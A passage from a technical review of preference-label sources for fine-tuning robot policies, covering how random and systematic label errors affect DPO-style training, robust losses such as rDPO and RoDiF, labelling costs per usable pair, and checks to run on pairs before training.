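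If the policy proposes the last two paths, the one that collides is labelled the winner. This error recurs wherever the demonstrator chose one side and the policy tends to choose the other. The score also favors candidates that copy the demonstrator's habits. If the demonstrator paused before closing the gripper, a candidate that closes it immediately is further from the demonstration than one that also pauses.

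The real-robot results fit this objection but aren't strong evidence for it. Seven tasks involved putting an unfamiliar object on a plate beside familiar ones. Hung and colleagues write that the demonstration score made the policy worse than SFT on most of them, including all the newly added tasks, but by success rate it was worse on three, equal on three and better on one. Overall, it succeeded in 28 of 70 attempts, compared with 31 for SFT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the subgoal score added, the policy succeeded in 42.

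More demonstrations would help only if they covered the same states. Tian and colleagues could use the closest of several reference videos, but measuring the distance between actions requires a demonstrated action from almost exactly the same state, and most datasets contain only one such action per state.

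## How wrong labels change the fine-tuned policy

Systematic and random label errors affect the policy very differently, even when the percentage of wrong labels is the same. A demonstration score that ranks the colliding path higher produces a systematic error, because it rewards the same wrong behaviour each time. When a tired rater clicks the wrong button, the error is random, and the next one may favour the opposite behaviour.

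### Random flips shrink the margin

Suppose people prefer a robot that lowers a cup onto a shelf to one that drops it there, with probability $P$, and chance flips each label with probability $e$. Lowering then appears as the winner with probability

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(P - \tfrac12\big)$$

Flipped labels move every preference towards 0.5, but they can't reverse it as long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half. With a true preference of $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed preference $P'$ is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Given enough data, DPO fits the margin to the log-odds of the labels, $\ln\frac{P'}{1-P'}$, so the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The policy still separates the two behaviours in the right direction, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it does so by 10.5 nats instead of 22.

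| True preference | Margin without flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Strong preferences shrink the most because the margin can't exceed $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, where $e$ is the fraction of flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the limit is 1.39. The policy therefore learns less about how much worse a smashed cup is than a slightly crooked one.

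Flips also increase the number of pairs needed. For a loss that corrects for flips, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a factor of roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. The policy then needs about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The derivation covers a simplified class of policies, so these figures are only a rough guide for a VLA.

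### Why small datasets get less protection

The observed preference of 0.74 is an average over many similar comparisons. A robot dataset usually has only one label for each pair, which is either right or wrong. The loss on that label, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin $m$ in favor of the labeled winner grows, even if the label is wrong, so no finite margin minimizes it.

If the policy can't distinguish flipped pairs from correct ones, the correct pairs limit how far the flipped ones can reduce the margin. For example, at a margin of 2 in favour of lowering the cup, a correct pair has a gradient weight of 0.12 and a flipped pair has 0.88. With four correct pairs for every flipped one, the correct pairs' combined weight is 0.48, which is less than the flipped pair's 0.88, so the margin shrinks until the two balance at 1.39.

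A model with billions of parameters can often tell preference pairs apart by details such as a red mug in the background. It can then fit every label, including wrong ones. If a flipped label favors dropping a cup in the scene with the red mug, the model can learn to drop cups when a red mug is in view. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference losses for language models, describes how DPO tends to overfit in this way when preferences look deterministic, as they do when each pair has only one label.

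Flipped labels also aren't spread evenly across a small dataset. If five pairs compare lowering with dropping and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is about a 6% chance that most of the five are wrong. With 25 pairs, the chance is below 0.1%. If the 30 real-robot rollouts in *GRAPE* amount to one pair for each of the 15 tasks, a single flip reverses all the preference data for that task.

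### When the errors point the same way

Suppose a program always labels the shorter rollout as the winner. In 80% of the pairs, one robot fumbles for a long time and the other works cleanly, so the rule is right. In the other 20%, one robot lowers the cup in 12 seconds and the other drops it from 5 cm in 8 seconds, so the rule chooses the drop even though lowering the cup is better.

The rule is wrong on 20% of pairs overall, the same rate as in the random example. With 20% random flips, about 80% of the labels on pairs that compare lowering with dropping would still favour lowering. The standard error of that share would be 13 percentage points with 10 such pairs and 1.3 points with 1,000, so more data would make the right answer clearer. Under the rule, none of these labels favours lowering, however many pairs there are, so more data only makes the policy more likely to drop cups.

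Whether a policy learns the right order therefore depends on the error rate within each kind of comparison, rather than across the whole dataset. It can learn the right order even if 40% of the labels are wrong in every kind. But if all the errors concern the same behaviour, a policy can learn the wrong order from a dataset that is 95% correct.

Training curves don't reveal the problem either. When 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a model that has learned the right preference agrees with only about 80% of the held-out labels. A model trained on labels that follow the shorter-is-better rule can agree with nearly all of its held-out labels, because they contain the same error. The dataset that teaches the robot to drop cups therefore looks cleaner than the one with random flips.

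Several of the label sources described earlier can make this kind of error. For example, cost functions can track the gripper instead of the grape, success detectors can misjudge outcomes because of the camera angle, and the likelihood term in Zhang and colleagues' score can favour short rollouts.

### Simulated raters

Researchers have mostly studied random flips because they are easy to simulate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wanted to test preference learning without waiting for people, so they wrote a program that compares two segments by their true reward. They then gave it one human weakness at a time:

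- *Stoc* chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so most of its errors are on close pairs.
- *Mistake* flips 10% of its answers at random.
- *Myopic* gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- *Skip* gives no answer when neither segment earns enough reward.
- *Equal* answers "equally good" when the rewards are close.

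Lee and colleagues tested two methods that learn a reward model and then train a policy on it, using two simulated walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the *Stoc* and *Mistake* raters. On four-legged walking, a hard task, the *Skip* and *Equal* raters were more useful than a rater who always picked the better segment.

Only *Myopic* errs systematically, by undervaluing what happens early in a segment. The benchmark never compares segments of different lengths, so the error of favoring shorter segments can't arise. Testing a method only with *Mistake* therefore doesn't show how either bias affects it.

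### Losses that allow for flips

If an engineer knows the flip rate, the loss can take it into account. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Two common corrections are conservative DPO (cDPO) and the robust DPO (rDPO) of Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

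cDPO treats each label as probably right. Its loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, a margin of 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, so no single label can push the margin towards infinity. IPO, another variant, limits the margin with a squared loss around a fixed target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

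rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the flips, so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The price is a stronger push from every label, including the wrong ones. At a margin of 3 and a flip rate of 20%, the gradient weight is 0.05 for DPO and −0.15 for cDPO, which pulls the margin back. For rDPO it is still 0.38.

rDPO is risky for small robot datasets. As the margin of a single pair grows, the subtracted term in its loss makes the loss fall without limit, so if a model can fit every pair separately, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee assumes bounded parameters, and the method relies on correct pairs to outweigh those with flipped labels.

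The main test of rDPO used 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random, to fine-tune a language model to write positive film reviews. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. By the factor above, 10,000 pairs at that flip rate are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which is still more than many real-robot datasets contain.

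Other results are less favourable. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a language-model safety dataset and found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but performance still fell considerably when more labels were flipped. cDPO is a form of label smoothing, which didn't help Lee and colleagues' reward models.

Neither correction fixes a systematic error, because both use the same flip rate for every pair. With the shorter-is-better rule, rDPO would push the policy harder than DPO towards dropping the cup. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers flips that an attacker places where they do the most harm, and counters them by removing part of the data's influence. Its guarantees cover only log-linear policies, and its experiments use text.

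### RoDiF: keeping policies that satisfy most labels

Vatsa and colleagues developed RoDiF for diffusion policies with unreliable labels. They treat every possible setting of the policy's parameters as a point in a space. Each label rules out the points where the policy doesn't rank the winner above the loser. If all labels are right, the policy that people want lies in the remaining region, but a single wrong label rules it out.

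RoDiF therefore discards policies conservatively, keeping every policy that agrees with at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the labels. With 100 labels and $\gamma = 0.3$, a policy can disagree with up to 30 labels and still be kept. The engineer has to set $\gamma$ at or above the true fraction of wrong labels.

For training, Vatsa and colleagues replace yes-or-no votes with soft ones. With $m_{i,t}$ as the margin of pair $i$ at step $t$, $M$ pairs of $T$ steps each, and their usual temperature of 1, the loss is

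$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma(m_{i,t}) - \nu(1-\gamma)MT\right)$$

where $\nu$ is close to 1. A soft vote changes fastest near a margin of 0 and hardly at all when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. At a margin of −4, the gradient weight of a pair is 0.98 under DPO, while the slope of a RoDiF vote is 0.02. RoDiF therefore largely gives up on the labels that contradict the policy most.

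The loss also stops training the policy once the votes pass the target. At the start, the policy equals its reference, so every vote is 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the target is only 20% of the votes, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Vatsa and colleagues found that this setting worked badly and suggest that it discards valid but imperfect rollouts. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the votes start above the target.

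RoDiF was tested on five simulated tasks from the D3IL benchmark. In each, the policy was meant to favour one way of doing the task, such as passing obstacles on the left or pushing a box from the inside. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate, then the share of rollouts that used the preferred way.

| Task | Before | RoDiF, no flips | RoDiF, 20% flips | RoDiF, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
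| Avoid obstacles | 78 / 20% | 88 / 88% | 86 / 86% | 84 / 84% |
| Push two blocks | 58 / 20% | 53 / 68% | 56 / 75% | 54 / 66% |
| Sort blocks | 82 / 23% | 84 / 38% | 79 / 34% | 84 / 33% |
| Align a box | 5 / 82% | 12 / 90% | 8 / 89% | 8 / 86% |
| Stack blocks | 23 / 26% | 29 / 52% | 25 / 43% | 27 / 41% |
| Average | 49 / 34% | 53 / 67% | 51 / 65% | 51 / 62% |

RoDiF kept about five sixths of its average gain in the preferred behaviour when 30% of labels were flipped. Success changed little, falling slightly on the pushing task. The differences on the last two tasks are uncertain because each had only 20 test rollouts.

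Vatsa and colleagues also trained the same policies with a standard DPO loss. DPO performed about as well as RoDiF with clean labels but fell behind as the flip rate rose. They also compared RoDiF with three other preference losses, apparently on the obstacle task, since the RoDiF figures are identical to those for that task.

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 / 88% | 86 / 86% | 84 / 84% |
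| CPO | 76 / 69% | 77 / 70% | 78 / 71% |
| IPO | 65 / 63% | 49 / 47% | 69 / 58% |
| SimPO | 43 / 43% | 10 / 9% | 27 / 21% |

RoDiF was ahead even with clean labels, so its lead isn't all due to robustness. CPO, which includes an imitation term, did no worse with flipped labels. IPO and SimPO both did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

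Vatsa and colleagues flipped labels at random, although they call the flips "systematic" at one point. Such flips are a fairly mild form of random error. On the obstacle task, they paired each of 20 winners with each of 20 losers to make 400 pairs, then reversed a share of them. At 20% flips, each good rollout still wins about 16 of its 20 comparisons. At 30%, the chance that a given good rollout loses most of its comparisons is under 2%. A rater who misjudges a rollout, by contrast, may mislabel every pair that contains it.

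RoDiF's guarantee doesn't require label errors to be random, but it ensures only that the right policy isn't eliminated. If the shorter-is-better rule mislabels 20% of pairs and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the right policy remains because it agrees with 80% of the labels. A policy that drops cups also remains, because it agrees with all of them, and nothing in the loss favours the right policy over it.

The choice of $\gamma$ also limits the test. On the obstacle and pushing tasks, Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ based on the flip rate they had introduced, which an engineer wouldn't know. On the other three tasks, they used 0.45 throughout, which an engineer could copy.

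### Errors by real raters and judges

None of the experiments discussed here fine-tunes a VLA on human labels with a measured error rate, so evidence about realistic errors comes from smaller policies and from label checks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates label errors that depend on the behaviour in the pair. Its experiments train walking and running policies with RIME, which learns a reward model and uses its predictions to filter out or reverse suspicious labels. The table gives the average final reward over five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

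| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Very different joint torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Hard for the reward model to rank | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Results varied widely between runs, and only two differences from random flips exceeded two standard errors. Errors linked to torque did less harm than random flips on Walker, probably because RIME could detect the pattern. Errors on pairs that were hard for the reward model to rank did much more harm than random flips on HalfCheetah. The model's predictions for such pairs are too uncertain to show that a label is wrong.

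Li and colleagues add that RIME was often not the best of the four methods they compared. It missed first place in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure is evidence against RIME.

The experiments also used labels from real vision-language models. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small Qwen model mislabelled 46% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The policy trained on its labels still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. Larger models made far fewer errors on this task, but policies trained on their labels scored worse than policies trained on random flips at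 the same error rates. Those comparisons used a single run each.

An engineer can tell little from label accuracy about how much wrong labels harm the fine-tuned policy without also knowing which pairs are wrong. Gemini's labels on the drawer and puck tasks of Luu and colleagues are an example.

People's labelling errors also cluster in certain kinds of comparison. Kadokawa and colleagues found them only on pairs of similar behaviours, where they should do relatively little harm. In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take computers apart, two raters agreed on all 100 successes but on only 93 of 100 near misses. This disagreement is inconvenient because near misses are often informative as the losers in preference pairs.

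A fixed success rule can be less reliable than people. *PROVE* (2026) reports that a second annotator matched the first on 95.4% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. Annotators then reviewed 8,677 rollouts on which the simulator's success test and a new automatic checker disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they contradicted the simulator 95.4% of the time. This isn't the simulator's overall error rate, because they reviewed only disputed rollouts. However, a faulty success rule makes the same mistake whenever the same situation recurs.

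Disagreement doesn't always mean a label is wrong. In *RoboArena* (2025), which compares policies on real robots, evaluators scored each rollout for partial success and chose the policy they preferred. The preference didn't match the scores in 11% of comparisons. In one case, both robots almost finished the task, but one moved decisively and the other got there by chance after several attempts. An engineer who treated the partial-success score as the truth would count that preference as an error and might remove it, although it contains information that the score lacks.

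## Choosing a source and checking the pairs before training

An engineer can tolerate some wrong labels if there are enough pairs, but on a real robot every pair takes robot time and a person's time. The choice of source therefore depends on how much of that time each usable pair takes, as well as how often the labels are wrong. A pair is usable if one behaviour is clearly better than the other and the pair passes the checks below.

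### Cost per usable pair

For a set of $u$ usable pairs from $n$ rollouts, the cost per pair is

$$c = \frac{F + n\,(t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{reset}}) + t_{\text{label}}}{u}$$

Here $F$ is the set-up work, $t_{\text{run}}$ and $t_{\text{reset}}$ are the times to run one rollout and put the objects back, and $t_{\text{label}}$ is the total time spent on labels or corrections. Robot minutes, human minutes and model calls have different prices, so they are best added up separately. On a real robot the human minutes usually matter most, because someone has to stand by while the robot moves.

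The real-robot set in *GRAPE* is a useful starting point. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 tasks five times each and kept 30 of the 75 rollouts. If they paired the best and worst rollout of each task, they got 15 pairs, one for every five rollouts collected. Testing took much more robot time, since they ran 300 rollouts for each policy they compared.

Fifteen pairs would also fit into one batch at the stated batch size of 16. If that size is measured in pairs, the single epoch of training was a single update, which seems too little to explain an 18-point gain. Perhaps it is measured in smaller units, or the set held more than 15 pairs. Anyone copying the recipe should check the number of updates as well as the number of pairs.

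Using a model to label pairs still leaves manual work. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on a real robot, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to compare camera images. Learning three tasks took about 950 episodes, each with 50 one-second steps and a five-second pause at the end. That is over 14 hours of robot time, and a person had to put the object back after every episode.

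| Work | Collected | Source of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 75 real rollouts on 15 tasks | Combined score | 15 pairs, if one per task |
| FlowPRO | Three rounds of corrections on four real tasks | Operator with a headset | 487 pairs |
| Xia and colleagues | 20 real rollouts with takeovers per task | Operator | Labelled actions, no pairs |
| Tian and colleagues | About a day of work on one real task | End user | 200 rankings |
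| Luu and colleagues | About 10 hours of queries | Gemini | 10,000 comparisons |
| *SPEAR* | About 950 real episodes on three tasks | Qwen3-VL | 1,880 comparisons, including any the model declined |

Usable labels can be far fewer than the comparisons requested. On a simulated drawer task, *SPEAR* measured the time needed to reach 30% success with InternVL3-78B, a large open model that took about 30 seconds per query. With randomly chosen pairs, the model abstained on 55.5% of 1,640 queries, leaving 729 labels after 13.6 hours, or 67 seconds per usable label. A small network that predicted which pairs the model could label cut the abstention rate to 29.6% and the time per usable label to 48 seconds, including the time to train the network.

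### Ten pairs from five rollouts

Five rollouts can be combined into ten pairs, so Zhang and colleagues' 75 rollouts, in groups of five, could have produced 150 pairs. Each pair would then seem to require far fewer rollouts, but the ten pairs from each group are not independent, because each rollout appears in four of them.

Suppose two rollouts succeed and three fail. They form six success-failure pairs, but all six come from the same five outcome labels, so if one of the successes is really a failure, three of the six pairs are wrong. A person who compares all ten possible pairs of rollouts gives ten answers, but once they have judged A better than B and B better than C, comparing A with C adds little.

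The engineer can use several pairs per task but should report the number of rollouts and tasks along with the number of pairs. Any held-out set should consist of whole tasks, or at least separate rollouts. Otherwise the same rollout can appear in both training and testing, and the model can look accurate because it has memorized that rollout.

A single correction also yields many pairs. In FlowPRO, a rewound segment of three seconds contains 150 steps and supplies about 100 starting points for contrasting action chunks, all of which depend on one operator's decision that the policy had gone wrong.

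### A budget for 15 tasks

The budget below compares four sources on the same scale, with five rollouts for each of 15 tasks. The times are assumptions, and an engineer should replace them with times measured in an afternoon trial.

- A rollout takes one minute and a reset takes another. A person is present for both, which makes 150 minutes for 75 rollouts.
- The policy succeeds in 28% of attempts, so 21 rollouts succeed and 54 fail. By the yield formula, about 12 tasks have both outcomes.
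- Writing a success criterion or a question for raters takes two minutes per task. Noting the outcome takes no extra time.
- Generated costs also need 20 minutes per task to read the code, check the keypoints and set the tolerances, plus about 30 model calls in total. They give every task a pair.
- A rater needs 40 seconds per comparison and at least six comparisons to find the best and worst of five rollouts. In one task, no rollout looks better than the others.
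- Each failure takes three minutes to rewind, reset and correct, and the engineer discards one correction in ten. Installing the software and training the operator takes eight hours.

The first three sources supply at most one pair per task. Correction supplies one pair per failure because the operator records a new winner each time.

| Source | Set-up (min) | Running and resetting (min) | Labelling or correcting (min) | Usable pairs | Minutes per pair, first round | Minutes per pair, later rounds |
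|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success labels | 30 | 150 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Generated costs with success labels | 330 | 150 | 0 | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Human comparison | 30 | 150 | 60 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Correction | 480 | 150 | 162 | 49 | 16 | 6 |

Generated costs take more of the engineer's time than any other source in the first round, but less than success labels afterwards, because the engineer can reuse the code. In the first round, the extra 300 minutes yield only three more pairs, or 100 minutes each. Using the costs might also improve the choice of pairs in the other 12 tasks, but the engineer should check that they change which pairs are selected before spending time on them.

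Replacing the human rater with a model saves at most 60 of the 240 minutes, because the robot still has to run and someone has to reset the objects. On a real robot, cutting the reset time from 60 to 20 seconds would save nearly as much and would help with every source.

The results also depend strongly on the policy's success rate. At 5%, success labels yield a pair for only three or four tasks, and each pair takes about 53 minutes. At 90%, correction takes about 26 minutes per pair in later rounds instead of 6, because the operator mostly watches the robot succeed. Xia and colleagues updated their policy every 20 rollouts and also found that the share of human intervention fell as the policy improved.

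### How cost shapes what the policy learns

Labels that take little effort to collect tend to cover differences that are easy to measure. *SPEAR* tested five vision-language models on pairs of images from a single demonstration. For drawer images one to five frames apart, the models declined to choose 61% of the time, and 61% of the answers they did give were right. For images more than 30 frames apart, they declined 12% of the time, and 99% of their answers were right.

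If an engineer queries equal numbers of both kinds, about 70% of the answers will concern the images that are furthest apart. The resulting dataset will contain plenty of evidence about whether the drawer is open but little about how well the robot grips the handle. Accuracy may also be lower on failed rollouts, where a later image isn't necessarily better.

In an ablation on the drawer task with a simulated judge, *SPEAR* reached 70% success by selecting pairs the judge could probably answer, and 21% by selecting pairs whose reward-model predictions were uncertain. Combining both criteria raised success to 81%. An engineer should therefore filter out pairs the judge probably can't answer, then favour those with uncertain predictions among the rest.

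When labels take a long time to collect, they usually come from few tasks and few people. Collecting 200 rankings for each of 15 tasks would take three working weeks at the rate Tian and colleagues report. An engineer with a deadline will probably cut the number of tasks, and one person may end up doing all the ranking. The policy then learns that person's preferences, even if the robot's users would disagree with them.

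Training also repeats scarce labels many times. In the third round of FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues collected 30 corrections per task, then trained for 25,000 steps with 20 samples per step. The new corrections supplied 70% of those samples, or about 11,700 samples per correction on average. If the only operator always turns the wrist before lowering the plug, the policy trains on that habit hundreds of thousands of times. Having a second person make a third of the corrections would take little extra time and show which habits the task requires.

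In simulation, resets need no human time, so success labels take almost no effort to collect, but they can only reflect what the simulator models. When the *SPEAR* policies explored on the real robot, their main failure was pushing too hard, for example against an object's handle. The researchers had to restrict the workspace and penalise movements that an obstacle blocked. A simulator with imprecise contact forces would be a poor source of preferences about how hard to push, however many pairs it produced.

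### Checking the pairs

An engineer can find many faults before training with five checks:

1. Have two people relabel a sample of pairs without seeing the existing labels.
2. Count how often the shorter rollout is the winner.
3. If a score has several terms, find out which term decided each pair.
4. Watch the winners.
5. Change one weight and count how many pairs reverse.

A reasonable sample for relabelling is 100 pairs from different rollouts. If the two people agree on 80 of them, the 95% interval for their true agreement is about 71% to 87%. Assuming independent errors, each person is then right on roughly 82% to 93% of pairs. With only 15 pairs, agreement on 12 is also 80%, but the interval is about 55% to 93%. The two people should still relabel all 15, mainly to find specific mistakes.

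If the two people disagree with each other, the question is unclear or the rollouts are too similar. Rewriting the question or dropping those pairs will help more than changing the source. If they agree with each other but not with the existing labels, the source probably has a systematic error, and the engineer should look for what the disputed pairs have in common. The sample should include pairs with equal outcomes, as it should when checking a cost function.

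A model judge also needs to be tested with each pair in both orders, and pairs whose label changes with the order are not usable. When *SPEAR* started from the prompt of *RL-VLM-F*, the model often chose the later candidate and mixed up details of the two images. Having the model describe each candidate separately before comparing them markedly reduced both problems.

For the length check, the shorter rollout should win about half the time if length and preference are unrelated. In a set of 100 independent pairs, more than 60 wins or fewer than 40 would be suspicious. In a set of 15, the count would have to be at least 12 or at most 3. A strong link between length and preference isn't always an error, since failed attempts often run until the time limit, so the engineer should repeat the count on pairs with equal outcomes. If the shorter rollout still nearly always wins, and speed isn't the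 goal, the set needs pairs in which the longer rollout is better.

The same test works for anything else that should be irrelevant, such as the camera, the time of day or the person holding the controller.

To find which term decided a pair, the engineer removes one term at a time and checks whether the order reverses. In many pairs no single term will be decisive because several favour the same rollout, and those labels are the least sensitive to the choice of weights. If the policy's own likelihood decided most of the pairs, training on the set mainly reinforces what the policy already does. If the generated costs decided none, the five hours budgeted for them had no effect on the labels.

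A reviewer can watch 15 winners in about 15 minutes, judging for each whether the robot should act that way more often. A poor winner is especially harmful if the loss also contains an imitation term, because the policy is then trained to copy the winner directly. In FlowPRO, the imitation term has a weight of 1 and the preference term a weight of one third. The better of two failures may be acceptable as the winner in the preference term, but it should not go into the imitation term.

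For larger sets, a reviewer can watch 50 winners chosen at random. If none of them is bad, the true share of bad winners is probably below 6%. Watching some losers is also useful for finding good recoveries that ran past the time limit.

The last check is to double or halve one weight, or change a tolerance from 2 to 3 cm, and rank the same rollouts again. If three of 15 pairs reverse, a person can watch those three and decide. If half reverse, the labels mostly reflect an arbitrary setting, and the engineer should revise the score before collecting more rollouts. If none reverse, the order may be stable, or the term may be too small to matter. Setting the weight to zero and then to a very large value will show which.

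### When to mix sources

Mixing sources is most useful when one source can't order pairs that another can. In the budget, success labels leave three tasks without a pair. Asking a person to compare the rollouts for just those tasks takes 18 comparisons, or 12 minutes, plus 6 minutes to write the questions. If two of the three tasks yield a pair, the total is 14 pairs at about 14 minutes each, which is slightly less time per pair than using either source alone in the first round. Corrections are better for tasks in which every attempt fails in the same way.

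Sources can also be used in sequence. *SPEAR* first trains the policy on reward code written by a vision-language model, then switches to a reward learned from comparisons. On the drawer task, the code is good enough to bring the gripper near the drawer, and in an ablation with a simulated judge, adding this first stage raised success from 25% to 67%. Across six simulated tasks, the full method reached 89% success, compared with 63% for generated rewards alone and 65% for a model's comparisons alone. The full method also explores differently, so combining the sources doesn't account for the whole gain.

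Each pair should carry a record of its source, so that the engineer can run the checks on each source separately. The training program should also draw a fixed share of each batch from each source. Otherwise, thousands of chunks cut from 49 corrections would far outnumber 12 pairs of whole rollouts in training. Wu and colleagues do something similar with data of different ages, drawing 70% of each batch from new corrections, 15% from older corrections and 15% from demonstrations. Whole-rollout pairs and chunk pairs may also need different values of $\beta$.

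A second source doesn't help if it misses the same things as the first. Keypoint costs and video judges, for example, both miss grip force. Before mixing the sources, the engineer should label about 20 pairs with both and have a person settle the disagreements.

| Source | Cost | Likely error | Built-in assumption | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | Low set-up cost; many rollouts if the policy nearly always fails or succeeds | Rewards lucky or unsafe successes | The final result is what matters | Tasks with a clear goal and mixed results |
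| Generated costs | High set-up cost per task, low cost per further rollout | Measures the wrong object, axis or distance | Positions of a few points describe quality | Repeated rounds on the same tasks, or limits on distance |
| Human comparison | Under a minute per answer, plus the rollouts | Guesses on close pairs; raters weigh qualities differently | The rater can see the difference and shares the users' taste | Preferences about style or care that are hard to write as a rule |
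| Human correction | A skilled operator throughout, and a reset for each matched pair | Unnecessary takeovers, late takeovers and operator habits | The operator's way is better and starts from the same state | Precise skills that the policy lacks |
| Vision-language judge | Seconds per query, plus the rollouts | Misses brief contact and force; may favour one position in the prompt | The images show what matters | Large sets with visible differences, after a check by people |
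| World model or distance from a demonstration | Model calls or simple arithmetic, with no new rollouts | Prefers a matching pose or the demonstrator's route | The prediction is accurate, or the demonstrated way is the best one | Short action choices close to recorded demonstrations |
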